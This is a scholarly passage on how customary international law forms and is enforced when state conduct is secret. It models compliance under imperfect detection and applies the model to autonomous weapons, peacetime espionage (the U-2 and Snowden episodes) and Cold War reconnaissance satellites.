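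The territorial sea is the weakest of the four examples. Verdier and Voeten (2014), in *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*, point out that even states claiming four or six miles accepted much tighter limits than later challengers such as Iceland, which claimed an exclusive fishing zone of fifty miles. The earlier claims, which ranged from three to six miles, were not uniform, but that range is hard to explain by chance or power alone.

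### Can a large group enforce a rule?

Norman and Trachtman answer the doubts about large groups most directly, with a model in which many states play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known end. Each state weighs the immediate gain from a breach against later losses when its victims retaliate. The result depends on how patient the states are, which economists measure with a discount factor. A state with a discount factor of 0.75 values a benefit due next period at three quarters of the same benefit today. Norman and Trachtman also include in this factor the chance that dealings will continue, so a government that expects to fall next month counts as impatient.

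Under what they call the Patience Condition, a state complies if its discount factor exceeds a critical value set by the payoffs. A larger group may raise or lower that value, depending on how group size affects the payoffs. In a shared fishery it probably raises it, because a cheat catches more fish when others hold back. With a common technical standard, a state that goes its own way may lose more as the group grows, so a rule among fifty states may be easier to sustain than one between two. If group size does not affect the payoffs, a multilateral rule is exactly as stable as the bilateral rules that make it up.

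Norman and Trachtman assume that only the injured state retaliates, which is the mildest response to a breach. If others join in, compliance becomes easier to sustain. States also deal with each other in many areas at once, so a government tempted to break one rule may fear losing cooperation under another. But the model works poorly between unequal states. If the victims are too weak to retaliate effectively, the stronger state will comply only if it is extremely patient or somebody organises wider retaliation.

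In 1980, after Iran had failed to protect American diplomats in Tehran, the International Court of Justice warned that such events undermine an "edifice of law" on which the whole international community depends. Norman and Trachtman cite this warning as recognition that even diplomatic protection has a multilateral side. The warning is evidence of what the judges thought, but a foreign ministry elsewhere might still have worried only about its own embassy.

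Goldsmith and Posner kept their position in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They accept that repeated dealings can sustain restraint, especially between two states. But punishing a breach burdens the state that does it, and in a large group each state would rather leave the punishing to others. They also reject the usual assumption that custom is "unitary, universal, and exogenous", where exogenous means that the rule acts on states from outside. In their view, payoffs explain how states behave, and calling the resulting pattern law gives states no further reason to follow it.

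Norman and Trachtman reply that this separates law from self-interest by definition. A rule that changes the payoffs has affected behaviour even if nobody obeys it for its own sake. States make custom collectively, and no single government can change an established rule alone. The rule defines what counts as a breach, brings with it general legal rules on remedies, and links compliance in one area to compliance in others. Norman and Trachtman therefore retain opinio juris, which they understand as a state's intention to propose or accept a legal rule.

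Norman and Trachtman have the stronger argument about definitions. Whether law contributes something of its own remains an open empirical question, because their basic model would fit any form of cooperation, including a non-binding norm. Answering yes would need evidence that states react more strongly to a breach of custom than to a broken political promise of similar importance.

### Reputation and precedent

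A state may also comply to protect its reputation. Guzman (2005), in *Saving Customary International Law*, set out a general rational-choice theory of custom, and later called reciprocity, retaliation and reputation the "Three Rs" of compliance. Reciprocity means that other states stop observing the rule towards the state that broke it, and retaliation means that they penalise that state in some additional way. Breaking a rule that others regard as binding also damages a state's reputation, so others have less reason to trust its next promise and may ask for more in return or refuse to deal with it.

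Scholars disagree about how far damage to a state's reputation spreads. The political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a state has several reputations, so a government unreliable on trade may still be trusted on arms control. Norman and Trachtman reply that this argument concerns treaties and that the reputations need not be completely separate. The degree of separation matters a good deal for military AI, because a defence ministry may care little about how its conduct affects officials negotiating on other subjects, such as fishing quotas.

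Verdier and Voeten doubt that any of these kinds of punishment explains custom very well. A rule of general custom is owed to every state, so suspending it for one offender is awkward. Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use in response to a breach, must also be temporary and proportionate under international law.

They draw much of their evidence from state immunity, the rule that protects foreign governments from lawsuits. States once granted each other absolute immunity. Many later moved to restrictive immunity, which lets people sue a foreign government over its commercial dealings. Norman and Trachtman had used this change to illustrate their own theory. In their account, a government that went back to claiming absolute immunity would have to grant it to others, and fear of a return to absolute immunity would keep states following the restrictive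 rule.

The record fits this account poorly. Italy was one of the first states to adopt restrictive immunity, yet when one of its government's trading ships was sued in the United States in the 1920s, Italy claimed immunity and won. Polish courts announced that they would grant absolute immunity only reciprocally, but then granted it even to states that had clearly abandoned it. For a fuller test, Verdier and Voeten's *How Does Customary International Law Change?* collected data on the practice of 121 states.

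Their alternative explanation is that governments care about precedent. Even when no one threatens it, a government may pass up the benefit of a breach because it wants the rule to survive and its breach would show other states that they can break it too. In 2009, for instance, the US State Department exempted the homes of some foreign officials from property tax. It reasoned that the United States owned more property abroad than any other government and would lose the most if states stopped granting such exemptions.

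Precedent also helps to explain how rules change. States differ in how much they value a rule and which other states they watch. A state that does little trading of its own has less reason to want absolute immunity, so it may switch early. Its switch weakens the rule, which may leave the next state with too little reason to uphold it, and others may follow in the same way. Britain kept to the three-mile limit while other states extended theirs, but began to claim more once it was bearing the burdens of restraint without the benefits.

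Ohlin (2015), in *Precedent and Custom*, asks whether this theory replaces the older account of retaliation and reputation or only supplements it. The claim that it supplements the older account is easier to defend, because a single breach can provoke the victim, damage the offender's reputation and encourage imitators. Ohlin also asks what would restrain a state in a one-off situation where long-term interests hardly matter. Concern for precedent would do little to restrain it, since a government that does not care about the future will not care whether the legal rule survives.

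### Adding secrecy to the model

Punishment, loss of reputation and fear of setting a precedent can deter a state from violating custom only if other states can find out about the violation. Verdier and Voeten write in a footnote that fear of setting a precedent, reciprocity, retaliation and reputation will all have little effect where practice is not public or violations are easy to hide. Norman and Trachtman leave the problem out of their calculations and state, "We assume perfect information in our model." They consider this reasonable because only the injured state retaliates, and it usually knows that it has been injured.

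Classified conduct breaks that assumption. The extension that follows is this text's own, not Norman and Trachtman's. It keeps the diplomatic-bag table and uses the usual letters for its payoffs:

- T = 5, for breaking the rule while the other state complies
- R = 3, when both comply
- P = 1, when both break it
- S = 0, for complying while the other state breaks it

The detection probability, *q*, is the chance in each period that other states discover a breach. Once they do, they never cooperate with the offender again. They never accuse an innocent state, and victims cannot infer a breach from their own losses. That last condition is realistic for a copied diplomatic letter. It can also hold for a missile strike if the rule requires a human to review the target, because the victim sees the explosion but cannot tell whether a human reviewed the target.

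Let δ (delta) be the state's discount factor. A state that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. The value of breaking the rule until somebody notices, V, is:

V = T + δ[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − δ)]

The state receives T now. With probability 1 − *q* nobody notices, and it starts the next period in the same position. With probability *q* it is found out, and receives only P from then on. Compliance pays when R/(1 − δ) is at least as large as V. Solving for δ gives the lowest discount factor at which the state complies:

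δ = (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P))

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach. The denominator adds to this the loss from retaliation, reduced by the chance that retaliation never comes. A state considering a single secret breach faces the same threshold. When detection is certain, the formula becomes Norman and Trachtman's.

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.50 when detection is certain, 0.67 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.91 when *q* is 0.1. As *q* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. For a government with a discount factor of 0.8, compliance is worth 15. A breach that others are certain to discover is worth 9, so the government complies. If the chance of discovery in each period is one in ten, breaking the rule until caught is worth about 19, so it breaks the rule. It would comply only if it expected at least a one-in-four chance of discovery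 in each period.

Nobody can measure these payoffs for a real government, but the direction of the result holds for any numbers ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Norman and Trachtman expect more frequent dealings to help, but these will do little for a secret rule unless they bring more chances of detection. Two air forces might meet every day without either learning how the other's software chooses targets.

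Heavier retaliation can make up for poor detection, because deterrence depends on the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it. At a detection probability of 0.1, the loss in each period would have to be ten times as large to bring the threshold back to 0.50. States might impose such a loss by linking the rule to trade or military aid. But allies would want proof before joining in, and an intelligence service that knows of a breach may be unwilling to show how it knows. For wider retaliation, the relevant probability is therefore the chance that a government finds evidence it can share.

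### Milder punishments and false alarms

Permanent retaliation is a generous assumption, because it makes the penalty for each discovered violation as severe as possible. Norman and Trachtman doubt that states would always carry it out, since everyone does better by forgiving the offender and starting again. They propose "penance" as an alternative, in which the offender complies for a period while its victim does not, and then cooperation resumes. They see something like this in the law of countermeasures, which aims to bring a state back into compliance.

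Under penance, an offender who is discovered loses R − S for one period. The threshold becomes (T − R)/(q(R − S)), and secrecy damages it much faster:

| Detection probability | Threshold with permanent retaliation | Threshold with penance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | No discount factor is high enough |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | No discount factor is high enough |

With these payoffs, penance deters a secret breach only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds. This is a serious problem for custom because the law generally allows this milder kind of response. If a state will probably escape a proportionate penalty, the penalty it expects is smaller than the gain it expects.

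False alarms make matters worse by reducing the reward for compliance. If other states wrongly conclude, with probability *f* in each period, that a compliant state has broken the rule, the threshold under permanent retaliation becomes (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P) − f(T − P)). At a detection probability of 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.77. At a detection probability of 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 removes the incentive to comply. At that false-alarm rate, even a state that always complied would face permanent retaliation after twenty periods on average.

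Such mistakes are easy to imagine with AI. A drone that fires because of a software fault may look exactly like one that its operators set to fire without a command. States can demand stronger proof before they retaliate, but they will then miss more real breaches. Milder punishment would reduce the harm from mistakes but also weaken deterrence. Inspection or shared records could improve detection and reduce false alarms, but governments would have to reveal some of what they now classify.

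### Breaches that set no precedent

A hidden breach escapes punishment, but it also gives other states no example to follow. If a government secretly lets software choose targets while its rivals keep a person in charge, the rivals have no new reason to remove that person. The public rule may survive for years even though one of its supporters has abandoned it.

This should make secrecy attractive to a state that wants to break a rule while everyone else keeps it. But Verdier and Voeten expect a state that wants a different rule to advertise its breach and declare that the law has changed, so that its conduct carries as much weight as possible as a precedent. England openly ordered the seizure of fishing boats in 1798, which was at least the kind of act that could have changed a rule.

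The surviving rule can be fragile, because other states comply partly in the belief that most of their rivals do. If a leak reveals all at once that several major powers have been cheating for a decade, states that were already close to giving up the rule may do so, and their open departures may persuade others. Under secrecy, a rule might therefore look stable for a long time and then fail quickly, whereas public breaches would have weakened it gradually and given its supporters time to respond.

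### Predictions for the cases

Of the four patterns, coincidence of interest survives secrecy best. A general who distrusts a program will keep a person in control whether or not anyone is watching. But this restraint will end if the program becomes trustworthy enough.

States can coordinate only on something they all know. They might readily agree on a signal that uncrewed ships use to identify themselves, because no state would gain from using a different one, but they cannot settle on a signal that each keeps classified. The software behind the signal can stay secret as long as the signal itself is public.

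Coercion also requires some ability to detect violations, because a strong state cannot enforce a demand if it cannot tell whether the weaker state has obeyed. Cooperation is the pattern most vulnerable to secrecy. It should hold where violations are easy to see and weaken as they become harder to find.

| Case | How easily can other states detect a breach? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime espionage | Poorly, when the spying succeeds | Fear of retaliation restrains little |
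| Reconnaissance satellites | Well for the satellite, less well for what it records | Open toleration can produce a rule about the satellite's presence |
| Nuclear testing | Well, where instruments such as seismic stations register the explosion | Cooperation on limits is possible |
| Cyber operations | Poorly, especially as to who was responsible | Restraint is weak and false alarms are a serious danger |
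| Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting | Well for the strike, poorly for the human's part in it | Limits on visible harm hold better than duties of human review |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Poorly | Human control lasts mainly where each state fears its own mistakes |
| Frontier AI models | Better for public products than for classified uses | States can cooperate on public conduct before classified conduct |

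These predictions concern behaviour, so a legal rule may exist even where the model predicts that states will break it. The predictions would be wrong if states kept to a burdensome rule for decades when breaches were tempting and almost impossible to detect. Fear of foreign reactions would then be a poor explanation for compliance, and the traditional view that states follow custom from a sense of obligation would look stronger.

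Enforcement inside the state is another possible explanation. Norman and Trachtman note that domestic courts that apply custom may build it into a government's own decisions. A military lawyer or inspector with a security clearance can notice a missing human review that no foreign government would discover, and can sometimes stop the operation. An officer may then face a quite high probability of detection even when the state's is close to zero.

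## Peacetime espionage

Nearly every state spies on others in peacetime and knows that others do too, but almost none claims a legal right to do so. Spying is therefore a good test of whether states can change the law through widely known conduct that they don't defend as legal.

Espionage here means collecting a foreign state's confidential information without its consent. No treaty or customary rule bans it as such. Navarrete and Buchan therefore ask whether the particular act a spy carries out breaks some other rule.

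Peacetime espionage often violates international law. Territorial sovereignty forbids a state to exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, including by sending agents in secretly or flying aircraft overhead. Foreign ships may cross a country's territorial sea only if their passage is "innocent". Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), passage is not innocent if the ship collects information to the prejudice of the coastal state's defence or security. Diplomatic law makes embassies, their archives and their official correspondence inviolable, so a host government may not bug an embassy. Diplomats must also respect the host's laws, which in most states prohibit espionage.

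Some spying breaks none of these rules. A state may listen to foreign radio signals from its own soil or from a ship on the high seas, and states now widely accept observation from orbit. Whether remote hacking violates sovereignty is still in dispute.

### The case for an exception

Several American scholars have argued that spying is too common to be unlawful. Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Michael Reisman observed in 1973 that formal protests were few compared with the amount of spying. They took this as "a deep but reluctant admission of the lawfulness" of gathering intelligence within customary limits. Catherine Lotrionte wrote in 2015 that state practice throughout history supports the legitimacy of spying, and that the many national laws authorising it are evidence of opinio juris.

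Ashley Deeks has made two separate arguments. The first is that states spied before the rules on sovereignty developed and kept spying afterwards, so it is hard to believe that they meant those rules to forbid it. The second, from *Confronting and Adapting* (Deeks 2016), is that governments are "on notice" that others spy on them, and those that do not object have tacitly consented to being targets. Deeks would therefore give intelligence services more latitude with rules that protect states than with rules that protect individuals.

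### Secret acts, denials and statutes

Navarrete and Buchan accept that spying is old and widespread. But hidden acts do not count as practice, so most of the operations that make spying look universal cannot be used as evidence of custom. When an operation is exposed, the spying state's response usually prevents it from supporting a legal right to spy. After a Soviet submarine ran aground in a restricted Swedish military area in 1981, Moscow said the vessel had gone off course in poor visibility. In 2003 Pakistan asked Britain for assurances that it had not authorised the bugging of Pakistan's embassy. Britain reportedly stressed the importance of good relations and neither confirmed nor denied the operation.

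Governments have been just as evasive when drafting treaties. In 1973 Fiji proposed that "any act of espionage" affecting a coastal state's defence or security should make a ship's passage non-innocent. The final text of the law of the sea convention refers to collecting information and leaves out the word "espionage". At a 1984 meeting of the International Law Commission, one speaker said of spying that "everyone engaged in that exercise, but everyone denied it".

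Surveillance statutes are harder to dismiss, because legislatures pass them in public. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets the president authorise some electronic surveillance inside the United States "notwithstanding any other law". The congressional committee explained that "any other law" included the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. It agreed with the administration that the convention did not prohibit the surveillance, but conceded that reasonable people might doubt this. This position is close to a public legal claim, though it was addressed to Congress rather than to other governments.

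Navarrete and Buchan answer mainly that such laws come from too few states, and that those states are too alike. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of cyber operations by a group of international experts, cites six countries whose laws authorise espionage, all European liberal democracies. Navarrete and Buchan add others, including Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the list is still far from representative. They compare it with a Canadian Supreme Court case in which about fifteen national claims to the continental shelf were too few to establish a customary right.

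This objection would weaken if more states passed similar laws. A more lasting objection is that a statute authorising spying governs what officials may do under domestic law, and may not address international law at all. In 2015 Canada let its courts issue warrants for surveillance abroad "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state". Nobody in the parliamentary debates argued that international law permitted such spying, and several members objected that the wording violated it.

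Canada changed its statute partly because of an earlier court defeat. In 2008 its intelligence service, CSIS, sought a warrant for surveillance abroad and argued expressly that state practice had created a customary exception. The Federal Court was not persuaded and refused the warrant. A domestic court thus enforced a customary rule that the target states could not have enforced themselves, since they presumably knew nothing of the plan.

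The restraint did not last. *Pragmatism and Principle* (Forcese 2016) recounts that a second judge allowed interception directed abroad if it was done entirely from Canada. CSIS then had allied agencies do the intercepting, some of it in third countries. In effect, it outsourced conduct that the first judge had considered inconsistent with international law.

### What *Nicaragua* requires

In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice asked whether states had gained a right to back opposition movements in other countries by often doing so. It said at paragraph 207 that a state may start to change an existing rule by relying on a new right or exception, but only if other states share that claim "in principle".

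The court found no such claim. States had defended their interventions under existing law, as collective self-defence against an armed attack. American officials had sometimes given other reasons, such as a country's ideology or level of armaments, but the court treated these as statements of policy rather than law.

This test is demanding but justified. If every breach counted as a proposal to change the law, rules would weaken whenever states broke them, and governments would have to protest constantly to preserve them. An express claim lets other states know what they are being asked to accept. It also has a drawback for the state that makes it, which must grant every other state the same right. Navarrete and Buchan suspect that most governments want to spy but do not want to license more powerful states to spy on them.

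Paragraph 207 can be read more loosely than they read it, with an explicit legal claim being the usual way to start a new exception but not a precondition for one. But the court rejected the supposed right of intervention because states had not relied on it, which favours the stricter reading.

### The U-2 debate

The US government came unusually close to making such a claim in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in Soviet airspace. On 9 May, Secretary of State Christian Herter admitted that the United States had been sending aircraft over Soviet territory and said the purpose was to reduce the danger of a surprise attack. Herter later told a Senate committee that he knew of no precedent for a head of state taking responsibility for espionage.

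When the UN Security Council took up the incident, Poland said that Herter's statement "attributed to the United States the right of espionage flights". It rejected any such right as contrary to sovereignty and said that no state's security interests could justify an exception. Poland was a Soviet ally and had reason to read the statement broadly. Herter had given a security reason for the flights but had not said that international law permitted them.

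Other members spoke about spying in general. France said that international law had no rules on gathering intelligence in peacetime. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, said that espionage was neither new nor rare. Even Poland, a Soviet ally, asked whether any country was entitled to cast the first stone. The United States cited about 360 convictions of Soviet spies in courts around the world.

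These remarks are good evidence that governments knew about one another's spying, but they do little to support an exception, because none of the speakers said that a state may fly through another's airspace to spy. According to Navarrete and Buchan, states agreed that the flight had violated Soviet territory, even though a few thought the law did not cover espionage itself.

Washington then said it would stop the flights, though by 1982 it was openly defending reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua. Herter conceded to the senators that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty", which overstates the law. The episode meets neither part of the test in *Nicaragua*, since the United States hardly made a legal claim and other states did not accept one.

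### After Snowden

In March 2013 an article published by the American Society of International Law described appeals to sovereignty against spying as "not serious claims", because state practice had accepted espionage (ASIL was expressing a common view at the time). A few months later newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had leaked about American surveillance around the world. Several governments then made exactly that appeal:

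| Government | What it said | Its legal position on the spying |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its agencies would keep gathering information on governments' intentions, as every other country's did | None stated |
| Australia | Every government gathers information and knows that the others do | None stated |
| Brazil | The surveillance was a breach of international law | Unlawful |
| Indonesia | Surveillance outside a state's own territory violated international law | Unlawful |
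| Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Uruguay and Venezuela, jointly | American espionage violated their sovereignty | Unlawful |
| Germany, about alleged British spying | Tapping communications from an embassy would violate international law | Unlawful if done from an embassy |

President Obama also said that few people doubted the legitimacy of spying on hostile states. He promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose. Deeks points out that legitimacy differs from legality. Obama's promise was a policy, and it implied nothing about whether the earlier monitoring had been lawful.

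Some protests were hypocritical. Deeks cites reports that Brazil had itself spied on Russian and Iranian diplomats. The protesting governments also said little about which rules the surveillance had broken. Both points give the protests less weight, but a government that secretly breaks a rule it publicly invokes has still not claimed an exception to it.

The International Court of Justice had a chance to consider whether peacetime spying is lawful when Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its internal discussions about a treaty and then seizing documents about the bugging from its lawyer's office. Australia would neither confirm nor deny the spying. The court granted Timor-Leste interim protection in March 2014, but the parties later asked it to suspend the case, so it never ruled on the alleged spying.

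### Is it enough that everyone knows?

Deeks's argument from notice exposes a weakness in the rebuttal. The International Law Commission's test is whether other states know of a practice, and it does not obviously require them to know of every instance. States that were spied on have also known of many intrusions. Foreign submarines reportedly entered Swedish waters at least 93 times between 1962 and 1980, and Nicaragua counted 996 unauthorised American overflights in ten months of 1984. If states had openly claimed a right to make such intrusions, other governments could have answered the claim even while other missions stayed secret.

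Secrecy matters more when governments know only vaguely what their rivals do. A government can know that its rivals spy without knowing whether they bug embassies, enter its airspace or copy its leaders' messages, and these acts break different rules. The scale and methods revealed in Snowden's documents surprised even governments that took spying for granted. Their earlier silence about espionage in general cannot show which of these rules they were willing to relax.

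States also have other reasons to stay quiet. A 1999 US Defense Department memorandum suggested that the lack of strong sanctions for spying might reflect a belief that a state has no standing to complain about something it does itself. A state that stays silent for this reason is showing embarrassment more than consent. Deeks goes further and would not let a state withdraw its tacit consent while it carries on the same kind of spying. That may be fair between two rivals, but it would let their hypocrisy create law for every other state.

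The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* (2019) argues that victim states that know of an espionage operation would be expected to protest, but leaves open whether other states must protest too. If they need not, most states' silence is not evidence of what the law is.

The legal scholar Julius Stone explained the missing legal claims more sympathetically. He thought governments might avoid defending espionage because the subject was awkward, just as friends avoid certain subjects, and not because they believed it unlawful. Navarrete and Buchan reply that governments readily defend spying when the law is on their side. In July 1960, for example, Britain told the Security Council that reconnaissance from international airspace or waters was permissible.

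The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since defending a flight over the high seas is less awkward than defending a burglary in a foreign capital. But even if Stone was right about the motive, other states had no legal claim to accept or reject, and knowledge of a practice does not change the law without one. The same would be true if every government assumed that its rivals let software choose targets but none said that the law allowed it.

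This objection does not defeat Deeks's point about the scope of the old rules, because a state needs no exception to a rule that never covered its conduct. The point is weak where a rule's text is explicit, as with information-gathering in the territorial sea, and for aircraft, since *Nicaragua* treated unauthorised overflight as a breach of sovereignty. It is stronger where a spy never enters the other country, and governments have recently begun to take public positions on that kind of spying.

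### Newer official positions

In 2022 Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* stated that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty and so does not violate international law. The U-2 and Snowden episodes produced no legal claim of this kind. Canada's claim is limited to remote activity, which it treats as outside the sovereignty rule, and it does not assert an exception to that rule for agents, ships or aircraft.

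Other states have taken the opposite view. Brazil repeated its objection in a 2021 position paper, calling the interception of telecommunications a wrongful act that violates sovereignty (the paper is reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia). In February 2024 the African Union said, on behalf of its 55 member states, that spying on data stored in another country violates that country's sovereignty even if it does no harm. Terry (2024) concludes in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that no special rule permitting harmless cyber espionage has formed.

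Terry is right that no new exception has formed, because states are openly divided. But this does not refute Canada's argument that the existing rule never covered remote copying, which is part of the wider dispute over sovereignty in cyberspace. The legal position of older forms of spying has not changed. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, senior State Department officials called its presence a violation of American sovereignty and of international law.

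Canada could make its claim and the African Union could reject it without Canada revealing any operation or the African Union knowing of one.

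## Reconnaissance satellites and the law of outer space

Photographing another country from orbit is a form of spying that states came to accept as lawful. They did so even though the United States and the Soviet Union, which at first did nearly all of it, kept their satellites' missions secret.

In the early 1950s it was unclear whether a satellite could lawfully cross a foreign country. Every state controls the airspace above its territory, but no treaty fixed the height at which airspace ends. An old maxim, *usque ad coelum*, extended a landowner's rights up to the sky. Applied to states without limit, it would have made every satellite's orbit a trespass over dozens of countries a day. Koroma (2011), then a judge of the International Court of Justice, explained that the early debate was mainly between the superpowers and centered on the analogy with air law.

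### A scientific satellite with a legal purpose

American officials were planning for this problem more than two years before the first satellite launch. President Eisenhower feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew little about Soviet forces. Early in 1955, a panel of his scientific advisers recommended a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space" in international law before military satellites followed. That May, the National Security Council policy paper *NSC 5520* repeated the panel's call to re-examine the law, and Eisenhower approved the plan.

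Hall's *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (1992) describes the scientific satellite as a "stalking horse" for the military one. The public announcement in July 1955 presented the scientific satellite as a contribution to science. In 1956 the administration restrained officials from discussing space flight in public because it did not want an international debate about overflight. According to The Space Review, historians developed this account in the mid-1980s from a partly classified copy of NSC 5520. They still differ on how much overflight mattered to the decision.

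In the end the Soviet Union set the precedent by launching Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. According to a NASA history, the satellite crossed international borders without diplomatic protest. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, remarked that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

Governments' silence about Sputnik was weaker evidence than Quarles suggested. Sputnik flew during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme for which both superpowers had announced satellites, so governments may have stayed quiet because they approved of the science. Loftus Becker, the US State Department's legal adviser, denied that the arrangements for that year had deprived the United States of its right to protest, according to a paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which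 runs American spy satellites. In 1959 a UN committee accepted that spacecraft could fly over any territory, but only for "peaceful uses".

Hall adds that the Eisenhower administration allowed officials only to study offensive space weapons, because deploying them could have threatened the precedent of free passage. This restraint fits Verdier and Voeten's theory that governments sometimes forgo actions to preserve a rule they value.

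### What Corona hid and what it showed

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film back to earth in a capsule. Officials disguised it as a scientific programme called Discoverer. *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007) recounts the first successful mission, in August 1960. It lasted one day and returned more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights had.

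The Kennedy administration tightened the secrecy. It created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in 1961 and classified its existence. In March 1962 it classified the details of all military space programmes, because keeping only the spy satellites secret would have drawn attention to them.

The United States did not try to hide the launches. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, which the United States had drafted. The resolution commended to states the principles that international law applies in outer space and that all states may freely explore and use space but none may appropriate it. It also called on states to register their launches with the UN. The United States did so, but without identifying the missions of individual military satellites.

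In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (May 1962), Kennedy asked his officials to consider what counted as legitimate use of space, and satellite reconnaissance in particular. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* (1962) advised against a "truly clandestine" programme with unregistered launches and public denials. Officials had already acknowledged developing the capability, and unregistered launches would have broken with a practice that the United States itself had proposed and could have undermined its claim that the satellites were legitimate.

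Corona was therefore secret in some respects and visible in others:

| Part of the programme | What other states could know | What it added to custom |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and orbit | The UN register listed launches, and states with the right equipment could track them | Repeated overflight, which other states could accept or protest against |
| The general aim of observing from space | An open secret, from press reports and earlier official statements | A question on which states could take legal positions |
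| The mission of a particular satellite | Officially concealed, though often guessed | Almost nothing |
| Cameras, photographs and the operating agency | Secret | Nothing |

### Moscow objects, then stops

After Sputnik, the Soviet Union could hardly object to satellites passing over its territory, but it did object to their use for observation. According to the paper that the NRO released, Soviet writers looked for a theory that would permit satellites like Sputnik but prohibit "space espionage". A United Nations committee recorded that the Soviet delegate presented a draft declaration of principles for space on 10 September 1962. Under one article, collecting intelligence by satellite was incompatible with humanity's objectives in space.

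Governments argued about whether observation from space was legal. Navarrete and Buchan record that in August 1962 Britain told a UN subcommittee that observing a state from outside its territory was not contrary to international law, and that Australia took much the same view. In December a Czechoslovak delegate argued that international law could not authorise in space what it prohibited on earth. These were public claims and responses of the kind that custom needs, and governments could make them without admitting that they operated spy satellites.

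Secrecy still hurt the American case. The CIA paper said that security rules kept diplomats from fully explaining the American position to allies, and that the United States risked isolation on points whose importance its enemies understood better than its friends did. It recommended telling selected governments about the programme orally, usually one at a time, and leaving no documents behind. It expressed doubt that the United States could win wide support for an express right to conduct reconnaissance from space. It favoured the phrase "observation of the earth" and advised avoiding a vote that the United States might lose.

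The Soviet draft still condemned intelligence satellites in April 1963, as The Press' *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963) reported. In May Moscow proposed that states need not return a spacecraft that came down on their territory if it carried spying equipment. Later that year the Soviet bloc dropped its objections. By then the Soviet Union was using its own supposedly scientific satellites to spy.

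US-Soviet relations were also improving. Cleveland and Meeker (July 1963) advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* that the nuclear test ban talks made agreement on space law more likely. They mentioned an American complaint to the UN that the Soviet Union had failed to register six launches. The United States could hardly have complained without detecting the launches itself.

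On 13 December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for space. The resolution repeated that all states were free to use space, and it did not prohibit observation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the resolution's main principles binding.

The treaty did not directly settle the argument about spying. Article IV reserves the moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Navarrete and Buchan describe this wording as deliberately ambiguous, since one side could read "peaceful" as non-aggressive and the other as non-military. The law professor Bin Cheng pointed out that the phrase does not cover the empty space through which satellites travel. Even the stricter reading would therefore not have banned Corona.

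A state does not concede that conduct is lawful just by dropping a proposed ban on it. But Moscow knew about the practice, could have protested, and had already shown that it thought the matter called for a protest. Its later silence is therefore much better evidence of acquiescence than other states' silence about Sputnik was.

### Cheng and "instant" custom

The speed of these events led Cheng to ask in 1965 whether the space resolutions had created "instant" customary law. He argued that only opinio juris, the acceptance of a rule as law, was essential, and that practice mattered as evidence of it. If states could show their acceptance in some other way, they would not need years of practice. A General Assembly resolution could in principle be such evidence, because nearly every government votes on it.

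Cheng nevertheless concluded that the space resolutions were not binding. The 1961 resolution only "commends" its principles, and the 1963 declaration provides that states "should be guided" by them. In Cheng's view, states that meant to recognise existing law had to make that clear.

The CIA paper stated that the United States was not yet legally bound by any commitment on the use of outer space and followed Resolution 1721 as a matter of national policy. Because the paper was secret, other governments could not take this view into account. In the December 1963 debate, the US representative said publicly that the new principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet representative promised to respect them. Those statements are stronger evidence of opinio juris than the wording of the declaration.

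Cheng's theory would let states make custom by declaration alone, which would be useful where practice is secret. But it removes the requirement of general practice, and the International Law Commission has since rejected instant custom. Voting for a declaration can also require little of a state. In 1963 most governments had no prospect of launching a satellite, so they gave up little freedom of action by endorsing rules for those that did. *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law* (Lee and Freeland, 2003) still described the exact legal effect of the declarations as somewhat controversial.

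Freedom of passage does not depend on the theory. By the end of 1963, satellites had been crossing borders for six years. Judge Manfred Lachs of the International Court of Justice explained in a 1969 dissent that launching states had not asked permission and other states had not protested, so the freedom quickly became law. The majority in the same case accepted that custom could form in a short time if practice was extensive and virtually uniform. On this account, custom formed quickly, but from practice that everyone could see.

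### Protecting satellites that nobody acknowledged

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting nuclear arms, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Neither side would accept foreign inspectors at its missile bases, so each would use its own satellites, sensors and other instruments to check on the other. The agreements call these "national technical means of verification". Each party promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal weapons from them.

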